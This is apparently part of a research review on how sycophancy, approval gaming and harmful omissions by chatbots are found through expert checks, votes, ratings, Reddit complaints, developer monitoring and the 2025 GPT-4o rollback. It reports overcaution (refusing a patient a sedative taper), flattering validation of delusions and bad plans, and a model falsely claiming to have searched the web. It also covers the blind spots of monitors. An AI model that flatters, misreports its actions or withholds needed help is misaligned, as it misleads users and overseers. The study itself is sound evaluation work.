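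One likely reason for these omissions is that the models did not treat the question as a request for a full consultation. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models did better when told to be complete, so lack of knowledge does not explain all of the omissions. Brevity doesn't fully explain them either, because one of the prompts that asked for completeness also asked for an answer of only 200 words.

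It is harder to argue that approval caused the omissions. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence, so we might expect training on approval to make answers fuller. But a rater who doesn't know that a test is essential can't reward a model for recommending it. Many of these omissions may therefore not be approval gaming, but training on lay people's approval would do little to fix them.

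### Disclaimers that vanished and caveats nobody needed

Some omissions, such as missing medical disclaimers, are much easier to find. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer did not replace medical advice, and checked the results by hand. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

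GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2022 model, so the 2022 figure reflects one company's product. Individual models also differed widely from the yearly averages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers in 2024. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and a simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

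A missing disclaimer also isn't necessarily an omission in the sense used here. Most people already know that a chatbot isn't a doctor, and a candid adviser doesn't need to keep repeating it. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though such advice is often more useful. The old disclaimers were badly placed, too. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions.

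Approval may have contributed to the decline, since raters could easily find boilerplate disclaimers irritating. Companies may also have removed them deliberately, or become less cautious as their models improved. Disclaimers on images were rarer in models that diagnosed more accurately (a correlation of −0.64), which fits either a product decision or training. Sharma and colleagues say they can't identify the cause from outside the companies. Even if approval was the cause, the change counts as gaming only where it made the answers worse.

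Misplaced caveats may lead people to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI decided whether to accept what it told them. When the researchers attached hedges to every wrong answer and no correct ones, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers barely changed. When the AI decided for itself where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on wrong answers. For the correct answers it hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The comparisons for self-chosen hedges were not statistically significant, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

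The capital-city experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable* also suggest that people recover more quickly from too many caveats than from too few. In one version, the AI hedged some correct answers in the early rounds. Participants averaged 66% on those rounds and 98% after the needless hedging stopped. In another version, the AI was emphatic about some wrong answers in the early rounds. Participants averaged 76% on those rounds and only 86% after it stopped. Each version had 25 participants, so the comparison is rough.

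Excessive caution can also cause omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios, most designed so that a model's cautious habits would conflict with what the patient needed. In one, a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam (Xanax) for three years has ten days of pills left and can't find a doctor to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five of its graded answers, though it warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule all five times.

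Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omissions than answers to doctors on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 points worse when scored by a separate automated judge. The two versions of each question also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the identity of the person asking may not explain the whole gap. Gringras suspects the cause is safety training that punishes harmful statements much more heavily than harmful omissions. That pressure is different from approval, and many patients would presumably have preferred the fuller answer. Users can also see this sort of omission and complain about it, because the model announced that it would not provide the schedule. They would not notice if an answer left out a treatment step they had never heard of.

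### News answers and unopened links

An answer can also fail because its sources don't support it, and readers can find that out only by opening the sources. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries did this for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. They assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They checked each answer's accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context.

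The EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, which was missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. ASIS reports that 81% had at least one problem when minor faults are included. It also reports that significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37%. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU wanted to repeat the research regularly.

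The journalists were well qualified to judge, but the products they judged compete with their employers and sometimes misquote them. That may have affected how serious they considered a problem, though a link that doesn't support a claim is a fairly objective fault.

The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. A fault in how Gemini found its sources or attached them to claims is a more likely cause than users' approval of citations. Approval could encourage poor sourcing, because people tend to favour answers with more citations and rarely check that the citations support the text. But that can hardly explain so large a gap between products with similar users.

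Ordinary users rarely do what the journalists did. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI-written summary above the results, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary. The 1% refers to visits, not people, but a human-written headline in The Decoder, *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, left out that caveat.

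Out of 1,000 news answers, about 310 would have a serious sourcing problem, and if readers opened sources equally rarely here, they would open one in only about 3 of those 310. This estimate is rough because many searches are trivial, people may check more carefully when the question matters, and some will check elsewhere. But people who open a page may not compare it with the summary, and even a careful comparison reveals only what the source contains. The coffee-shop owner could open every link in her review and still not learn that she needs a cash reserve.

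### How far to trust the experts

Expert checks depend on what the experts are told to look for. Gringras had two automated systems score the answers for harmful omissions. One followed a detailed protocol for each case, and the other, a cheaper judge, used a simpler rubric. The cheaper judge found no harm in 477 of the 551 answers (86.6%) in which the detailed review had found some. Two physicians then applied the simpler rubric to 100 answers, and they agreed with the cheaper judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better (kappas of 0.57 and 0.75, against 0.58). The rubric limited the penalty for withholding information when the answer referred the patient to usable help, so more expertise would not have closed the gap between the two systems' scores.

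The detailed review may also have been wrong. Claude Opus carried it out and graded some of its own answers. The cheaper judge, a Google model, found almost no difference between what Claude Opus told patients and what it told doctors, although that difference is the paper's leading example. In the alprazolam case, ten days is too short for a safe reduction according to the benchmark's own reference answer, so reasonable doctors could disagree about whether refusing a schedule was an omission at all.

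Experts agreed more closely in the study by Wu and colleagues, where the three ratings of an action fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. But those physicians mostly worked in academic medical centres and judged one action at a time. Specialists with similar training can also overlook the same problems.

Small samples limit what experts can find. An expert who checks 100 answers has a 90% chance of seeing no example of a fault that affects one answer in 1,000. Researchers also choose cases in which they expect problems. Gringras, for example, kept only scenarios that had triggered excessive caution in at least four models during trials. This is a sensible way to study a fault, but it can't show how common the fault is in public use.

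Products also change faster than researchers can publish. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025 and Sharma and colleagues in April 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading models in both studies. While Wu and colleagues were still testing, one company told them it was in the middle of an update and asked them to repeat the test. Their study has also gone through more than one version. Gringras cites an earlier one, with 31 models, in which omissions made up 76.6% of all clinical errors. The newer figure of more than 80% covers only severe errors, so the two are not directly comparable, but most of the errors counted in both versions were omissions.

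## Votes, ratings, complaints and provider monitoring in deployed systems

Expert checks cover a few thousand answers at most, and researchers often pick questions on which they expect trouble. Records of real use are much larger, and users choose the questions themselves. The main records are votes between two answers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, public complaints, and developers' analysis of conversations. A developer learns of a fault from users only if someone notices it, blames the system and reports it, and the developer then recognises that the report reflects a real problem. Each record captures a different part of that process.

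### Votes for answers with more citations

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts, opened a section for chatbots that search the web in March 2025. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published the data from the section's first seven weeks, which included 24,069 conversations by 11,650 users in 136 countries, and 12,652 votes.

Voting makes attribution and reporting easy. The user sees two replies to the same question, so she can hardly blame her own wording for the difference between them, and the site asks her to vote. The site collected about one vote for every two conversations. But a vote doesn't show what the user noticed. She may have preferred a reply because it was right or because it looked thorough.

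To estimate what attracts votes, Miroyan and colleagues used the same kind of formula that reward models use, adding terms for features of the replies such as length and number of citations. Length and citations both had positive coefficients (0.334 and 0.209), so voters tended to favour longer replies and replies with more citations.

They then used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split each reply into claims and judged whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With either coefficient, a reply one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale would have about a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though there may have been too few of them in 800 conversations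 to detect one.

An irrelevant citation is often hard to spot. Miroyan and colleagues inspected examples and found pages on a related topic, invented connections, and claims that differed subtly from the source. To notice the problem, a voter would have to open the page and compare it with the text, and Pew's browsing data suggest that few people open it. A citation that doesn't support the text is therefore expert-visible gaming if training has rewarded it, although the checker needs only a few minutes, not special expertise.

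The study doesn't prove that the links themselves won votes, because systems that cite more may also search more thoroughly and write better answers. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its contests with a large search setting and 57.6% with a medium one, and the larger setting retrieves more sources. The votes also aren't random. On 100 sampled contests, excluding ties, three expert annotators agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knows what she wanted from the answer.

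Side-by-side voting could expose omissions that don't show up in other records. If one review of the coffee shop warned about cash and the other didn't, the owner would see what the second review lacked. But her vote would count against the omission only if she preferred the less cheerful review, and if both reviews left out the warning, she couldn't discover that by comparing them.

### Correcting a leaderboard for style

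Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a public ranking, which gives developers a reason to make answers longer and more decorated. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site's operators, who have since published as LMArena and Arena, tried to separate style from content. They modelled the probability that model A beats model B as

σ(s_A − s_B + γz)

where s is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two replies divided by their sum, and then normalised. Before normalisation, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, because an extra 20 tokens matters more in a short reply. The regression estimates all the strengths and weights together, so a model gets no credit for votes that its style predicts.

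LMSYS corrected its model rankings for reply length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest weight (0.249, against at most 0.031 for each of the others). The formatting weights were larger when length was left out, presumably because long replies also tend to contain more lists and headers. The correction moved some models considerably in the rankings.

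| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, three of these models tied for sixth place. After it, the highest and lowest of the three were 14 places apart. A developer reading the original table would have correctly concluded that users liked all three about equally, but might also have concluded that they were about equally good.

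A correction of this kind can also take credit away from better answers. LMSYS acknowledges that length may correlate with quality, for instance when a model explains its reasoning step by step. A review made longer by the warning about cash loses the same credit as one padded with compliments.

The formula also corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure. Arena later added the number of emojis and the tone of the reply, which another language model classified on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result. A rival leaderboard also corrects for how long a reply takes to load, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

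Developers can easily count emojis, and they can count irrelevant citations by checking the links. Missing warnings are much harder to count, because someone first has to decide which warnings each answer needed.

### The experimental Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena. Testers soon noticed that it performed quite differently on other platforms. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta had entered an "experimental chat version". This version wrote longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth with Chatbot Arena's style correction switched on. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

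The correction for length and formatting therefore explained little of the gap between the two versions. The experimental version may have given better answers to the kinds of questions people ask on the site, or it may have appealed to voters in ways the correction didn't measure. Its rank also dropped when Arena added corrections for emojis and tone, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Thirty places may also be a smaller difference than it sounds, since The Decoder notes that many models' scores differ only slightly.

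Voters liked the experimental version, but their votes did not reveal that it differed from the model available elsewhere. The people who raised concerns had compared the two. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests so anyone could read the winning replies. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies.

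As of December 2025, LMArena's policy is to treat a score from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. Developers may still test several variants before releasing one. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Fresh votes remove that error, but they don't help if the chosen variant really is the best at pleasing voters, because it will please new voters too.

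### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Most chatbot users have no second answer to compare with the first, and they can rate the one they get only with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined such ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. (This is not the Sharma who studied medical disclaimers.) Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access that outsiders rarely have.

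They first analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone astray:

| Type of distortion | What could happen | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user forms a false belief | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement | The user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
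| Action | The AI makes choices that ought to reflect the user's own values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Sharma and colleagues call these forms of "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually shows only that harm could follow. Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential for distorting reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality.

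The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. An average over all conversations therefore understates how often the problem arises when people ask about their own lives.

Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort someone's view of reality. In one group of conversations, it used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Most outsiders would immediately recognise this as a bad response, but the users, who had often asked whether they were crazy, took each confirmation as evidence.

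Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect higher ratings for personal topics. A developer who relied only on these ratings would have judged these conversations to be better than average.

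Ratings fell where users expressed regret. The researchers looked for signs that a distortion had affected someone, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and later writing "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs got more than average. Many who adopted false beliefs had thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators.

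The low ratings are partly a result of the method. The classifier identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just complained to Claude are unlikely to rate the conversation highly. But the contrast still shows that users are likely to give a thumbs-down after they recognise the harm, because someone who still holds the false belief sees no reason to complain.

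Even regret often comes too late to affect the rating. The analysis treated each transcript separately, so it would not count a user as regretful if she realised her mistake a month later and never returned to the conversation. The coffee-shop owner might rate her review on the afternoon she receives it and run out of cash eight months later. Developers that train on ratings, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew, would train on her opinion from that afternoon.

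A distorting conversation might also rate well for ordinary reasons. It may have been helpful in other respects, and the rating in this analysis applied to the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues argue only that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed these features and disliked them.

Anthropic's reward model scored such replies less favourably than the raw ratings suggest. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations and selected the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They sampled up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Sampling more replies did not much change the share of disempowering replies among those kept. Training with this reward model would apparently not have made the behaviour much worse,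 but would not have removed it.

### How few people rate anything

A user who clicks thumbs-down has noticed something, blamed the reply for it and reported it, but the click doesn't show what was wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the reply may have had no fault, or the user may have missed the fault or enjoyed it.

Most conversations produce neither. Han and colleagues' figure of one heart per 1,000 Meta AI messages is for a different product and a different button, but gives an idea of the scale. If one conversation in 1,000 were rated, about 76 of the 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for distorting reality would receive a rating, and an unusually large share of those ratings would be favourable. An engineer reviewing conversations rated thumbs-down would find few of them.

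People who rate conversations are also unlikely to be typical users. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations may over-represent problems, and that the kind of people who give feedback may change over time. If a developer fixes crashes and obvious mistakes, complaints about them disappear from the ratings, so another fault can make up a larger share of rated conversations without becoming more common.

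Asking more users for ratings would reduce this problem, but not the deeper one, which is that many users rate conversations highly even when those conversations distort their beliefs. If a chatbot asked every user for a thumbs up or down after every conversation, the developer would only get a more accurate measure of how much users liked such conversations.

### Complaints on Reddit

Complaints give details that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating lacks, because people say what annoyed them and how they found it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. 54,014 users wrote them between July and December 2025. The researchers read part of the material closely and grouped what people said into themes, paraphrasing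 individual comments to protect the commenters.

Many users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases. One complained that every answer opened with praise, even for a routine programming question, and said the chatbot should just answer. Others reacted to words such as "beautiful" and "fantastic", or to the offer of further help at the end of an answer. Some had learned to skip the compliments, which solves the problem for them but doesn't alert anyone else to it.

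Other users tested the chatbot on something they already knew. A person who was relying on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately flawed business ideas, and it supported all of them. The coffee-shop owner could have done the same by describing a plan that she knew would fail. Some users pretended to be somebody else. One played an irrational and hostile character, and ChatGPT went along uncritically.

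Users also compared ChatGPT with Claude, Gemini, web searches or books, and found that a rival criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Some compared versions of ChatGPT from memory, which is less reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, but the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in 2025 was released in April. The user may have meant the version before that update, but a developer couldn't tell from the comment.

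Finally, some users asked the same question in different ways. One found that ChatGPT leans towards an allergy as the explanation when a user asks whether bananas cause allergies and mentions feeling unwell after eating one. It gives a balanced answer when asked neutrally about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. Researchers use a similar method when they ask a question with and without a hint. The test is imperfect because feeling unwell is also relevant medical information that a good adviser would take into account.

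These methods differ in what they require of the user and in what they can expose.

| Method | What the user needs | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting stock phrases | Some experience of the chatbot | Praise | Agreement in a neutral tone |
| Testing it on something familiar | Knowledge of the subject | Agreement and errors in her own field | Faults in answers about everything else |
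| Comparing sources | A second source and some time | Errors and omissions that the second source doesn't share | Faults common to both |
| Rewording the question | A suspicion that wording matters | Answers that follow the user's hint | Faults that appear however she asks |

Comparing sources and rewording the question are the most promising methods for expert-visible gaming, because neither requires the user to know the answer. A second chatbot might mention the cash reserve, and the owner would understand the point immediately. But both methods take effort, which people make only when they are already suspicious. Language models also tend to make similar mistakes, so a second chatbot is a less independent check than it seems.

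Users can sometimes notice an omission without help if they know the missing fact better than anyone else. One person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied statistics about illnesses whenever asked, without questioning whether this was a good idea. A doctor who didn't know the person would have seen nothing wrong with the figures, but the user knew that looking them up set off a spiral of worry.

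### What complaints leave out

Everyone who complained had noticed something, so the collection shows that users can detect flattery and agreement, and how they do it, but not how many others received the same treatment and missed it. A reader who never found out that a review had left out the cash warning would not have posted about it. A user who believes that Claude has uncovered a conspiracy against her would not complain either, and if she posts, it may well be to praise the chatbot.

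The search terms narrow the collection further. Noshin and colleagues searched the forum for 73 terms taken from research papers, including "flattery", "praise" and many phrases containing "sycophancy". The search could miss an accountant's post that ChatGPT had forgotten about working capital, because the post might contain none of these terms. Some terms, such as "letter", "press" and "conversation", were so general that they would bring in posts about unrelated subjects.

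Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the Reddit discussion they studied expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, about 10% expressed positive ones, and about 8% concerned custom instructions to reduce it. They got these figures by counting words from prepared lists, and describe them as estimates, not true rates. The similar shares of negative and positive feelings don't show that ChatGPT's users are evenly divided, especially since Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technical than the public.

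The positive comments show that users can notice validation without objecting to it. Some, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, valued it. One commenter, who claimed to work in mental health, defended GPT-4o's encouragement as healing. A user who feels this way may recognise the behaviour and still give it a thumbs-up. Whether it is gaming depends on whether the encouragement made the answer worse, which can't be determined from the comment or the rating.

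Complaints can also change what other people notice. One user was convinced that a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it, but lost that confidence when many people came to see such praise as built into the product. This didn't require anyone to review the project. As the theory of partly informed raters suggests, knowing how a system generally behaves can make up for not being able to judge a particular answer. But that knowledge can also discredit deserved praise. The user lost all motivation and no longer knew what to believe, although the project may have been good.

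### When the developer reads the conversations

A developer can analyse conversations itself instead of relying on users to notice and report problems. The analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations is a detailed public example. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion and wrote short descriptions of what had happened in the flagged ones. Finally, software grouped similar descriptions and a language model summarised each group, so researchers could study patterns without reading users' private messages.

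This method can find cases that no user complained about, even when the user was delighted. The people who thanked Claude for confirming a conspiracy, for example, would never have appeared among the complaints. The method resembles the auditor who reads other people's conversations in the experiment with simulated users, where a chatbot misbehaved only with the few users who rewarded it.

A developer can also see things that the user can't. OpenAI's researchers found, for example, that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator and then claimed to have searched the web. The user can't tell from the reply what the browser did, but the developer's log contains both the claim and the action. Monitoring works best on this kind of deception because the grader needs no special knowledge to see that the two don't match.

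The grader can't use the log to check a false statement about the world. To find the mistake in the review's account of company law, the grader must know that landlords often ask for personal guarantees and remember this while reading. A model that tells a user she is a prophet is much easier to catch than one that invents a plausible statistic about open-access publishing. Sharma and colleagues found that outright fabrication was a rare cause of distorted beliefs in the conversations they flagged. That may be true, but they would have found the same thing if the grader had missed the convincing fabrications.

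The grader's blind spots make this worse. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the grader was a related model from the same company. If both had learned that a business review covers the menu, prices, staffing and marketing, the grader would not mark a review as incomplete for leaving out anything else.

The initial screening also discarded purely technical conversations because they had little to do with the user's values or view of the world. That was sensible for a study of disempowerment, but conversations like those in the debugging experiment, in which a chatbot endorsed students' mistaken theories about their code, might never have reached the second stage. The low rate for software development is therefore little evidence of whether Claude agrees with programmers' mistakes.

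### How accurate the monitoring is

Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier with human judgements and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is easier than it sounds because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases, and would score above 99% on a random sample of conversations. The test set may well have contained many more severe cases than a random sample, but the 95% figure still doesn't show how often the classifier rated them correctly.

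Measuring rare faults requires an especially accurate classifier. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations means about 1,140 were flagged as severe. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, about 300 of those flags would be false. Missed conversations lower the estimate. The first screening stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe feature, so about a tenth never reached the main classifier. Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture, not a precise count.

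The grouped summaries helped reveal some classifier mistakes. One classifier was supposed to find users who treated Claude as a master, but one group of its cases involved users who made Claude call them "Master". Anyone who reads the summaries can easily see errors of that kind, but they can't see a kind of fault that the classifier misses entirely, because those cases are never grouped.

Even with monitoring, the developer also has to do the fourth step, working out what a change in the figures means. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The new models are a plausible cause, since the timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued for months instead of happening all at once. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different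 people may have started giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, partly because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they had to use the rated ones.

An A/B test would separate them much better. If Anthropic gave randomly chosen users the old model and others the new one in the same week, changes in the public's habits would affect both groups equally, and the classifier's constant errors would largely cancel out. The test could then show that the new model validates delusions more often, even if it couldn't measure exactly how often. It would still miss any fault that the classifier can't recognise.

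Giving the grader better instructions is the most direct way to extend monitoring to omissions. On the medical benchmark IatroBench, a judge with a simple rubric passed most of the answers that a judge with detailed protocols had faulted. A developer could ask specialists to write such protocols for common requests, such as how to reduce a dose of a sedative, and have the grader apply them to every matching conversation. The grader could also check whether reviews of business plans cover cash reserves. Somebody would have to think of that check first, and the developer might learn that it is needed from, for example, an accountant's complaint about a review that left them out.

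## Case reports: who noticed particular failures, and how

In April 2025, users took about three days to expose a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that had passed OpenAI's tests and pleased the people who tried it before release. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed its staff, so the record of who noticed the problem and when is unusually clear. In other well-known cases, a lawyer, an academic or a research group found the failure by checking something that earlier readers had accepted.

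### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, did best with users, and OpenAI released it.

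HH combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal based on thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger. This makes approval gaming the most likely explanation, but OpenAI called its assessment early. Neither of its accounts mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away.

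| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

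The automated tests were unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattering replies more.

Hands-on testing worked better. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting to the release.

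Specialists noticed something before the public did, but OpenAI released the model because trial users liked it. The specialists knew how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave and spent a lot of time with each new version. They didn't need to know about medicine or business. OpenAI has since promised to block releases if specialists raise such concerns, even when A/B results look good.

### Three days in public

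OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and published little detail. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", but by Saturday he had admitted that it "glazes too much" (flatters excessively), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

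Users were soon posting screenshots on Reddit and X. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". In another, ChatGPT appeared to say it was proud of someone for coming off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that when a user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a joke, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

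By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Why trial users liked it and the public denounced it

Most users may have kept liking the new version while a minority forced its withdrawal. The A/B test measured the average user's response, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users". OpenAI has not said whether average ratings fell after the release.

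The best-supported explanation for the minority's success is that some replies were extreme and easy to share. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 produced something absurd enough to post. A trial of 100,000 conversations would contain 10 of these, which would hardly affect an average rating. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation a week, there would be 50,000 a week. Strangers could judge a screenshot in seconds, and they could try the prompt behind the $30,000 example themselves because Willison had passed it on. Trial users had seen the same model, so its extreme replies alone can't explain why they reacted differently. They generally had no reason to think that others were getting the same treatment, whereas anyone reading Reddit that weekend could see that others were.

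A sudden change is a weaker explanation, because trial users had presumably also switched versions overnight, and complaints had started before the April update. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published three days before that update was complete, describes Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about ChatGPT's relentless cheerfulness since an update on 27 March. Users may have objected to the April version so quickly partly because many of them already knew what to look for.

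What probably mattered more in the backlash was that some users could compare the praise with something they were sure of. The person with the joke business plan knew that it was worthless, and so did the user who mockingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that it "has potential". Being able to compare two replies doesn't explain the backlash, since users in the trial preferred HH's replies.

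The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that flattering answers win a side-by-side test but become unbearable when every answer flatters. OpenAI's first account was similar, saying the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation fits the complaints about the March update, which built up over weeks, better than the April backlash, which began within a day or two. OpenAI has not said how long its trial lasted.

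### What the rollback left in place

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored the late-March version, which users had already been complaining about, because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Public pressure therefore removed the most extreme version but left a milder, still sycophantic one as the default.

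People experiencing some of the worst effects of ChatGPT's validation could not see them. In March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The senders were writing out of enthusiasm, not to complain, but Altman found the emails odd enough to ask colleagues to investigate. OpenAI's monitoring team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

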